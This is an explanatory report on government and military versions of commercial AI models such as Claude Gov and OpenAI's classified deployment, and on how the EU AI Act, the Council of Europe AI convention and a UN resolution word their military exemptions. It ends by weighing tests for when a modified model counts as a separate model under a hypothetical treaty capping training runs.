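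Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. The court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. Clearinghouse's running record of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as open in mid-November. The designation under the 2018 law stays in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

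### Suppliers outside the United States

Armed forces outside the US also buy from commercial developers. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives French forces access to the company's models on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral, which is based in Paris, sells its models to businesses and publishes the weights of many of them. In February 2025 it had also announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes drones and military software.

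Allied governments can also use an American model, Llama, under the exception that Meta widened in 2025.

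## How does a government version differ from the commercial model?

The models that replaced Claude on the Defense Department's classified networks have the same names as commercial products, and developers publish little about how the military versions differ. Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, is the best-documented case because the lawsuit over the company's designation made technical details public. It was also the first of its kind, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

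Most details in the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California come from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an interest in the outcome, but the government did not rebut his account of how deployed models work, and itself relied on his description of the department's testing. The main source on OpenAI's classified version is the company's own blog post of 28 February 2026.

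Layer by layer, the versions compare like this:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Anthropic's base models | Very probably the same base as a commercial Claude; Anthropic has not said which | Probably a commercial base; OpenAI has not said |
| Post-training | Teaches refusals suited to the general public | Fewer refusals, more skill with intelligence material | Includes safety training; other changes unknown |
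| Filters and monitoring | Detect harmful use in real time and can sometimes intervene | Record risk scores but cannot intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Usage rules | Public usage policy | Looser contract terms, with two firm bans | All lawful purposes, with some stated limits |
| Hosting | Anthropic and commercial clouds | Partners' platforms, including classified networks | Cloud only, never on devices in the field |
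| Who can see the prompts | The customer and Anthropic's automated safeguards | The government side, but not Anthropic | OpenAI's filters; staff access unclear |
| Who can replace the model | Anthropic | Anthropic supplies a new model; the department tests and approves it | Unknown |

### Do the versions share base weights?

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the San Francisco lawsuit, contains the most direct public evidence. Its list of Claude's defense uses includes "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". If this description is accurate, Anthropic adapted an existing Claude model rather than training a new one. The quoted phrase doesn't name Claude Gov, but the complaint describes no other version made for classified networks.

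The timing and size of Anthropic's July 2025 award also suggest that it did not fund a separate base model for Claude Gov. Agencies were already using Claude Gov four months before the award, and the whole award would not have paid for the computing for a training run as large as Model A's.

Which Claude model Anthropic used as the starting point for Claude Gov is unknown. It could have taken a finished commercial model and trained away some of its refusals, or started with a base model that had not yet learned to refuse. When Anthropic introduced the Claude Gov models, it called them "custom" but did not say which model they were based on. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* quotes a press release in which Ramasamy said the company had "custom-built" them. Both terms could describe either a fine-tuned model or a new one.

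Sometimes a government customer uses the commercial model. Before Claude Gov, agencies could get Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which were also sold commercially, through Amazon's cloud. The weights were presumably identical, and only the hosting and terms differed.

For the other suppliers, shared weights are an inference. Reuters found in February 2026 that most of the custom tools AI companies were building for the US military ran only on unclassified networks, so their classified versions are recent and little about them is public. Names such as ChatGPT Mil and Gemini for Government suggest a common origin, but a company can use one brand for several models. The "familiar commercial experience" that the department promised with ChatGPT Mil consists of chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up for particular tasks. These are interface features, and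 OpenAI could offer them with a different model.

Emil Michael's remark that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT is somewhat better evidence, because it suggests that they get models from the same series of releases as the public. Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", which implies that the suppliers adapted existing models. But this is a reporter's description, and it may mean only that they changed some settings.

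OpenAI says it does not give the department "non-safety trained models". This statement rules out a raw base model, but it is consistent with supplying either the ordinary commercial model or a military variant with its own safety training.

### What the further training changes

Anthropic says that, compared with its commercial models, Claude Gov refuses less often when handling classified information, understands intelligence and defense documents better, is more proficient in languages that matter to national security, and interprets complex cybersecurity data better. In its complaint, Anthropic adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations or threat analysis.

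The difference that matters most to an intelligence analyst may be that the government version refuses fewer requests. A commercial model given a document with secret markings has some reason to treat it as a leak and decline to summarise it. The analyst works with such documents all day, so a model that won't summarise them is useless for the job.

Anthropic also says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. Its announcement includes no results, and the pass mark must differ on some questions because the customer wants answers that the public version withholds. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Anthropic says that the document applies to "mainline, general-access" models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The passage doesn't name Claude Gov, but a model for intelligence agencies is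 an obvious candidate, so outsiders can't assume that the published constitution describes the version soldiers used.

Anthropic says it neither trained nor tested Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. A government version may therefore be no better prepared than the commercial model for some of the most dangerous military uses.

It is much less clear what OpenAI changed. The Intercept received two documents indicating that the department had asked OpenAI to minimise its models' refusals. OpenAI and the department said that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such provision. The drafts are still reasonable evidence of what someone in the negotiations wanted, and Anthropic had already delivered a version with fewer refusals.

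### Filters, monitoring and usage rules

Commercial Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which, according to Lin, records risk scores for prompts but can't stop a request or influence the model's answer. Anthropic can't read the scores, and Lin does not say who can. Presumably the department or the company hosting the model can, which would mean the customer is monitoring its own use.

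Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts either, which left it with only the contract to hold the department to its usage limits.

OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement. It says in its post that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protective software around the model. It runs and updates classifiers, which sort requests or answers by risk, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". It criticises other AI companies for reducing their safeguards in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. That description fits Claude Gov, at least with respect to filters.

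It is uncertain how much OpenAI can learn this way. A classifier has to process a prompt to judge it, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff can read flagged prompts or what happens after a warning. Some of its red lines also depend on facts outside the conversation. A request to rank possible targets may look the same whether an officer will review the list or a machine will act on it.

OpenAI also restricts where its models run by not supplying them for edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as the one aboard a drone. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a device, so a model that runs only in the cloud can't power one. The restriction would keep the model off the drone, but a model in a data center could still help choose what the drone attacks. US forces reportedly used Claude to identify targets, which did not require putting it aboard a weapon.

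The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than the red lines in the same post. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, so the government could not loosen the limits later by changing its own rules. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the phrase about law, regulation and policy has no date. OpenAI also says that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

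### Where the model runs, and why it stays the same

Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on defense systems ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor. Anthropic said in July 2025 that Claude Gov ran on Amazon Web Services and that Palantir had built Claude into workflows on classified networks. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its own deployment.

Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, will work with the defense contractor Leidos to run its commercial cloud inside data centers accredited for secret intelligence. A model can be moved into such a data center without changing its weights.

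Once Claude is running there, it stays as Anthropic delivered it. In the memorandum behind the supply-chain designation, Michael warned of "drift", in which the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic answered that a deployed model can't change by itself and that the company can't alter it. Running a model means reading its weights and calculating with them, and in this kind of deployment nothing writes the results back into the weights.

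Anthropic can't fix Claude with a small patch. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The cloud providers and the department test each new model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't carry out or supervise these tests, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

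The government later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery. Lin pointed out that the government never explained in the record why its own tests would be too weak to find hidden biases. In some cases they probably would be, because such tests only sample the model's behaviour. They should catch a refusal that happens every day but may miss one that happens only in rare circumstances, though the department has the same problem with every supplier.

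OpenAI's arrangement leaves more room for change after delivery. Even if the weights stay fixed, the company can update the classifiers around them, so the system might start blocking something it used to allow. By the companies' own accounts, OpenAI kept more technical control over its classified deployment than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov.

Testing also delays government versions. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join GenAI.mil, but they only arrived at the end of August 2026. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT Mil first went through months of security testing. Commercial customers got newer models in the meantime. Anthropic alone released two new Claude models in February. A soldier and a civilian may therefore use models from different generations on the same day, even if each government version began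 as a commercial one.

The software around the model can lag as well. The official who worked faster with Claude at home also complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface other programs use to call a model, and no way to build agents. But the platform's staff were teaching sailors to build agents in July, so access may vary by user.

Little else is public about Google's and xAI's versions. On GenAI.mil, Gemini and Grok, like ChatGPT Mil, run at Impact Level 5, the department's highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Vincent attributes the Grok models there to Starshield AI, a name that matches SpaceX's line of government services. Neither company has disclosed enough about its filters, monitoring or access to prompts to fill a column in the table.

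### A health agency and the three branches of government

A case from 2025 makes it hard to treat "government version" and "military version" as the same thing. The commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency. Lin does not describe the prompts, but a likely guess is that they concerned dangerous pathogens, because a public health laboratory has ordinary reasons to ask about things that Anthropic would not want Claude to explain to a stranger.

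The order doesn't show whether Anthropic and its partners solved the problem by changing the weights, the filters or only some settings. A civilian agency needed looser safeguards for civilian work, so an inspector who found a version of Claude with unusually few refusals could not conclude that Anthropic had made it for the military.

In the other case, Anthropic made an offer to the whole federal government. It announced an agreement in August 2025 with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to provide Claude to each of the three branches for $1. FedScoop's *Anthropic offers Claude AI to federal agencies for $1* (2025) notes that approval for members of Congress and the judiciary was still pending. Most people who work in these branches have nothing to do with the military. Lin lists the recipients as the civilian executive, the legislature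 and the courts.

Lin writes that the agreement offered Claude Gov, but GSA (2025) named two other products, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. Anthropic had restricted Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments, which would exclude most court clerks and congressional aides. GSA was a party to the agreement, so its product names are probably right, and Lin probably used "Claude Gov" loosely.

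Anthropic's similarly named products are quite different. It sells Claude for Enterprise to businesses. Claude for Government has FedRAMP High authorization, a federal security approval for cloud services, according to an Anthropic help page. Carahsoft, the reseller, promised agencies the company's frontier models "with continuous updates as new capabilities are released". A tax official using Claude for Government would probably have had models close to those businesses were using, while an intelligence analyst using Claude Gov had a specially trained model that changed only when the department approved a replacement.

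GSA ended the agreement after President Trump's February 2026 order, about five months before the offer was due to expire. If the agreement had continued, a treaty exemption for every "government version" would have covered a judge's research assistant as well as a targeting cell.

### Training on classified data

The known differences between the government and commercial versions so far lie mostly in what the model refuses, which material it handles well and what surrounds it. Training models on classified data, which the US Defense Department has been discussing, would go further. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the department planned to set up secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on such data. These versions would be separate and only for military use, according to Engadget's *The Defense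 Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

Until then, as The Decoder explains, models could process classified data but not be trained on it. If an analyst puts a secret report into a prompt, the model can summarise it without any change to its weights, whereas training on the report would change them. Anthropic's July 2025 award already included prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", but if The Decoder is right, that data can't have been classified.

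The department would still own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to access it. The department intended to try the method on unclassified data before using classified data. These plans were under discussion, and the reports do not show that any training on classified data had begun.

Such training would widen the gap between versions. The military copy would contain knowledge that no commercial model has. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reprints the opening of the original report, which warns that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. A user might then draw out secrets by asking the right questions, so the Pentagon would have to treat the weights as secret too. The developer could not sell that copy to anyone else or let outside researchers test it, and most of its own engineers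 could not examine it.

The copies would also diverge over time. Whenever the developer released a better commercial model, the department would have to repeat the classified training on the new one or keep using the old one. At present, a developer can use what it learns from improving a government version to improve its public models. It would have to be far more careful with lessons from a model trained on intelligence reports, because those lessons might be secret.

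Even so, the military copy would start from weights the company had trained for the market. The reports give no figure for how much computing the classified training would take. If it resembled ordinary fine-tuning, nearly all the computing needed for the secret model would have been done in training the commercial one. Whether the result would count as a separate model depends on how a treaty defines a model.

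## How do existing AI laws and agreements word their military exemptions?

Negotiators who wanted a military exemption could copy existing wording. The European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the UN resolution that created a new scientific panel all exclude military matters. Britain has proposed a fourth instrument, the Manchester Compact, whose scope has not been decided.

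None of the four limits AI training. The AI Act mainly regulates the sale and use of AI, the convention protects human rights, and the UN panel writes reports. Wording that works well in one of them could have quite different effects in a treaty that limits training runs.

| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | UN panel | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force, applying in stages | Open for signature, not in force | Members in office since February 2026 | Proposal without a public text |
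| What the exemption depends on | The purpose of a sale or use | Whether an activity relates to national security or defense | A "military purpose", at no stated stage | Unknown |
| Base model that also has civilian customers | Covered once it is on the market | Probably covered for civilian purposes, but the defense clause is vague | Open to study as a civilian product | Unknown |
| Who decides what is military | The supplier first, then authorities and courts | In practice, each state | Nobody named | Unknown |

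### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models already apply, according to the European Commission. Other parts were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but by April 2026 the Commission had proposed changing that timetable.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private companies as well as armies, and applies whether or not the system has been modified.

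The EU AI Act's exemption is use-based, but it also considers the purpose of a sale. It does not depend on why the developer trained the model. A European Commission question-and-answer page instead describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military, defense or national security purposes. That would be a development-based test, and it would give a different answer for a shared model. Gemini would fail that test because it was not designed exclusively for those purposes, but the Act exempts an army's military use of it.

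Recital 24 covers AI systems with both military and civilian uses. Suppose the company behind Model A, the imaginary model above the treaty's cap, sells a chatbot in Europe to both businesses and armies. The company has to comply with the Act because the chatbot also has a civilian purpose, but the Act doesn't apply to an army's military use of it. If the company sells a separate government version only for military use, that version is exempt. If the army then lends that version to a relief agency, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the agency has to make sure the system complies.

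The same weights can therefore be exempt in one use and regulated in another. The Act can handle this because its duties attach to separate sales and uses. A cap on training can't be divided this way, because all of Model A's training goes into one set of weights. An inspector can't permit the training run only "in so far" as it is military.

The word "exclusively" would be more useful to a treaty. A developer can't exempt a product from the Act by adding a military customer or by deleting a ban on military use from its website, as OpenAI did in 2024. It would have to give up the product's civilian customers. If a treaty exempted only training runs that were exclusively for military purposes, Model A's run would not qualify.

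### Systems and models in the AI Act

The military exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers "AI systems" and does not mention models. This looks deliberate, because the same article's exemptions for scientific research and for development before release both cover "AI systems or AI models". The Act also separately imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market.

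Read literally, the exemption can cover the system an army buys but not the base model inside it. A developer that sells the base model to both armies and civilians would still have its duties for that model.

The Act is less clear about a model that a company supplies only to armed forces. One argument for exempting it is that Article 2(3) also leaves member states' national security powers untouched, whoever they entrust with the work. A court might also find it odd to exempt a targeting system but regulate the model it runs on. Recital 24 doesn't settle the question because, like the exemption, it refers only to systems. Whether a government version counts as a new model is a separate question, for which the Commission looks at how much training compute the modification took.

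The Act also largely does not regulate training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25 cites innovation and the freedom of science as the reasons. So nobody has to decide whether Model A is military while the company is training it. A treaty meant to cap training runs would exempt all of them if it copied Article 2(8).

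### Who decides under the AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider classifies its own product first. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that a system's intended purpose is the one its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. National market surveillance authorities then monitor compliance, and the Commission wants them to interpret the Act's exclusions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

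The court has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice fall outside this definition. Member states may define their essential security interests, but they can't exempt themselves from EU law just by invoking those interests.

The Act has no comparable definition of a military purpose. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit law centre, criticised this omission in the draft and asked whether the exemption would cover peacekeeping and conflict prevention, which need not involve lethal force. It also asked about systems that companies build without a government order, to sell only to armies. The final text exempts those systems, since the purpose of the sale is enough to qualify them.

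It remains difficult to say whether office work is a military purpose, for example if a European army used a platform like GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal for commercial models, to fill in travel forms. Under the guidelines, the exclusion depends on purposes and uses, not on who is acting, which suggests that the Act still covers ordinary paperwork. A defense ministry could reply that running an army is itself a military purpose.

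### Reasons and objections

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the exemption partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states alone. It adds that public international law is a better framework for regulating AI used for lethal force and other military purposes. This argument suits a targeting system much better than a chatbot that drafts memos, and general-purpose models do a lot of that kind of drafting.

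Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Act's exemption arguably conflicts with the Court of Justice's case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court limited the national security exception to what governments do by themselves, and held that EU law applies once a state involves private companies in a field that EU law covers. The AI Act's exemption, however, also covers private companies. If the court followed that ruling, the national security part of the exemption could become much narrower for commercial suppliers, including those that supply the same models to civilian and defense customers.

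Vogiatzoglou also worries that governments will stretch "national security" to cover policing or border management, because the court separates national from public security mainly by how serious and specific a threat is. A developer can't know how serious or specific a threat will be when it puts a product on the market.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act does not require companies with both civilian and military customers to develop a second, non-compliant system, since an army may use the compliant one. This counts against a further prediction, that such companies will have to develop at least two systems. Some suppliers make separate versions anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but not because of the Act.

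### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI commits states to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, calls it the first legally binding international instrument on AI, but it won't bind anyone until it has five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members.

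As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) also announced. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the Council's member states must still ratify before the convention can enter into force.

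Article 3 of the Council of Europe's (2024) AI convention treats national security and defense differently. A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. "Matters relating to national defence" are outside the convention's scope. So a state could choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, but the convention does not cover its army's work. The European Commission (2025) dropped this distinction when it proposed that the EU join, and described both subjects as excluded.

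The exemption depends on the activity, which can be development or use. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) includes every stage from a system's design to its retirement, including building a model and fine-tuning an existing one for a particular task. Fine-tuning a commercial model for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt, even though the same developer's work for a bank is not.

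The report adds a limit to the national security exemption, similar to the EU's. The exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, and dual-use systems remain covered when they are intended for other uses. A base model with civilian customers would therefore stay covered for its civilian purposes. The report may help readers understand the convention, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

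The defense clause has no such limit. It lacks the word "exclusively", and the explanatory report's sentence on dual-use systems concerns only national security. "Relating to" is also very broad. If a company trains a base model for the market but has already promised it to the armed forces, a government that wanted to exempt the training run could plausibly claim that it relates to national defense. Of the wordings in force or on offer, this one is the most likely to exempt Model A if a training treaty copied it.

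The convention applies directly to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, which, under the explanatory report, includes work under a government contract. A developer's contract with a health ministry is therefore covered, and a contract with a defense ministry would be too if the convention did not exclude defense. For other private activity, each state declares how it will deal with the risks. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies in full, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

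### Research under the convention

Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, once systems become available, they should in principle comply, "including in regard to their design and development".

Reviewing the design after release may be good enough for a human rights convention, since much of the harm comes from use, but it is too late for a training cap because the model has already been trained.

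Karolína Babická and Cristina Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, argue in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) that without any control at the start, developers can create technology that violates human rights by default. They point out that the original version of the convention explicitly covered design and development.

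### Who decides under the convention, and why defense is out

Article 3 does not appoint anyone to judge whether an activity concerns national security or defense. It refers to each state's own interests, so in practice each state would decide for itself. Council of Europe members are still bound by their older human rights obligations, so the European Court of Human Rights could still rule on whether the activity violated someone's rights.

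The drafters took the defense clause almost word for word from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes national defense from the Council's scope. Babická and Giacomin accept that the Council has no authority over matters such as military spending and operations. But they say human rights law still applies, and they cite the European Convention on Human Rights, whose rules for suspending some rights in wartime imply that it applies to war.

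Critics of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI object that its national security exemption is a blanket one. The European Court of Human Rights usually tests whether a particular restriction of a right is legitimate, necessary and proportionate. The exemption does not require that test and includes only a general reminder to obey international law. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) opposed the limitation during the negotiations and stressed that states must accept the European Convention on Human Rights before they can join the Council.

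Babická and Giacomin also report that the European Commission lobbied to explicitly exclude systems developed exclusively for national security and defense, to match the AI Act. They contrast this with what human rights groups wanted. For a shared model, though, this exclusion would have been narrower than the exemption the drafters chose, because a model with civilian customers was not developed exclusively for defense.

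### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states discuss policy. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits the resolution and both bodies' activities to "the non‑military domain" and excludes AI "for military purposes".

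The negotiators changed this wording several times. The second revised draft, published among the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. Under the third draft, the resolution did "not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The fourth draft, of July 2025, dropped "development or use" and extended the exclusion to the panel and the dialogue.

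The third draft excluded both development and use. It isn't clear why the final version dropped those words, but the result is vaguer. AI "for military purposes" could mean AI built for an army, or any AI that an army uses. The exclusion is in the preamble, where the Assembly gives background, but the United Nations treats it as a real limit. It tells the public that the panel will examine AI "in the non-military domain".

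If a company sells a model to both civilian and defense customers, the panel can probably study it as a commercial product. For example, the panel could report on what Gemini can do, but not on how soldiers use it. Findings about the base model would often apply to the military version too, except where the developer has changed its refusals or skills. The resolution's scope clause doesn't specify who decides unclear cases, so the panel will presumably decide them as it plans its reports.

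The panel regulates no one, so this wording has little practical effect for now. If a treaty gave an inspectorate the same mandate, a developer could argue that any model with a defense customer was partly outside that mandate.

The limit does not seem to have caused much public dispute. A likely reason for the limit is that states already discuss military AI in other UN forums, such as the talks on autonomous weapons. The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, but for other reasons. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), the United States disliked how the UN had chosen the members and refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

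### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Britain hopes to conclude this "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

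The announcement does not mention armed forces or say whether the compact would be legally binding. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those details may give the first indication of the compact's scope.

Without an exemption, the duties to disclose risks and admit independent experts would apply to developers regardless of their customers, and would cover a base model that a developer also supplies to an army.

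Some kind of military exemption still seems likely. Britain has signed the Council of Europe convention, which leaves defense out. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham announced an AI defense partnership with the United States alongside the G20 plan in a UN speech in September. Stan adds that President Trump rejects global AI rules, and leaving armed forces out would be an obvious concession to offer him. Whether armed forces are exempt could also affect British law, because the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

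Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction. That danger would arise during a model's development and would be the same whether the first customer was a bank or an army. The compact could still address it if the exemption covered only military use of a finished product. But an exemption for any model with a military purpose might leave out most of the developers Burnham has been phoning, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all supplied the US military.

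## Would a government version count as a separate model under a treaty?

A copy of Model A with extra training for the armed forces differs from the commercial Model A in some of its weights, what it refuses and who may use it. Existing law doesn't settle whether these differences make it a second model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act leaves open both what a model is and how much change produces a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues doubt that an objective answer exists, because software doesn't come in separate units the way physical products do.

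A treaty would need an answer anyway, because a state that wants to exempt its military version has to say where that version begins.

### Five possible tests

The simplest test is whether any weight has changed. An inspector takes a fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from all its weights, and counts models with different codes as separate. The code has to be calculated from the weights rather than from the file that stores them, because saving the same model in another format changes the file. This test is objective but far too sensitive. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and each rounded copy would count as a new model. A developer could also get a version counted as a new model by changing a single weight.

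A compute test measures how much further training the variant received. The inspector divides the operations used in that training by those used in the original training, and the variant counts as a separate model if the result exceeds a set share. The developer can supply both figures in advance, but they show little about what changed, since a short training run can remove many of a model's refusals.

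A capability test compares what the two models can do, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to run one. In the first, each model gets a score in four broad cognitive domains, and the inspector adds up the absolute differences. If a variant scores three points higher than the original in one domain, one point lower in another and the same in the other two, its distance from the original is four. In the second, both models answer the same multiple-choice questions, and a formula rates their agreement from −1 to 1. A rating of 1 means they always choose the same option with full confidence, and 0 means they agree only as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would.

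Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad scores for general-purpose models, partly because they better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks. But broad scores would hardly change for a variant that improved at only a few tasks, and an army might order just such a variant. They set no threshold for either measure and leave that choice to policymakers.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. If the commercial model refuses to answer questions about weapons, a government version with the same knowledge but fewer refusals scores higher and looks more capable. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary EU code for developers of general-purpose AI, addresses this by giving evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A treaty inspector would need the same access to both models.

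Under a declared-purpose test, the inspector compares what the developer's contracts and documents say each version is for. The AI Act has a similar test for high-risk systems, treating a change of intended purpose as a substantial modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that this test doesn't suit general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says more mildly that the purpose of such systems can be harder to discern. If both contracts allowed "any lawful use", the inspector would have nothing to compare. Otherwise, the developer could choose the result by rewording its documents.

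The last test is descent, which treats all versions that came from the same pre-training run as one model. An inspector uses training records and saved copies of the weights to trace a version back to its original run. Renaming or retraining a version doesn't change its origin. But a developer can get around the test through distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model. If the student starts from fresh weights, it can acquire much of the teacher's skill without descending from it.

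### The European Commission's rule

The closest thing to a working rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decides whether a further-trained model counts as separate by looking at either the model it descends from or the compute used in the further training, depending on who does that training.

For the original developer, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run. Any later development "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider" belongs to the same model, before or after release. The Commission explains that developers compress, merge and distil their models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it sets no amount of further training at which the developer's own model becomes a new one.

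Under the Commission's compute threshold, any other company or agency that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version, with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. The new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and finds that the final version makes explicit that the threshold does not apply to the original developer.

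Few modifications are likely to reach one third. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases "exceptional circumstances".

It is not always obvious who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's interface, for example, both are involved. The European Commission decides case by case and says control over the weights may be an important factor. This could matter for a government version if the developer's staff do the training inside a secure government facility, on weights that only the government may remove.

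The Commission also says that developers of the most powerful models should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including computing used to generate private synthetic data that they later discard. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the computing used to train the teacher model in distillation. The Commission allows their estimates to be off by up to 30 per cent.

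If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold for the most powerful models becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. For a model as large as Model A, that is 50 times lower than a third of the compute actually used. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but that it had not committed to doing so.

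The guidelines are not binding and interpret only the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU's AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for them, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Three versions of Model A

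Model A took 5×10^26 operations to train, and the imaginary treaty caps civilian runs at 10^26. Consider three versions that its developer might supply to the armed forces:

- The light version is the government version from the earlier example, with 1×10^24 operations of further training.
- The heavy version has 2×10^26 operations of further training on classified data.
- The filter version has exactly the same weights as the commercial Model A, with looser filters around them.

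| Test | Light version | Heavy version | Filter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | New | New | Same |
| More than a third of the original compute | Same (0.2%) | New (40%) | Same (0%) |
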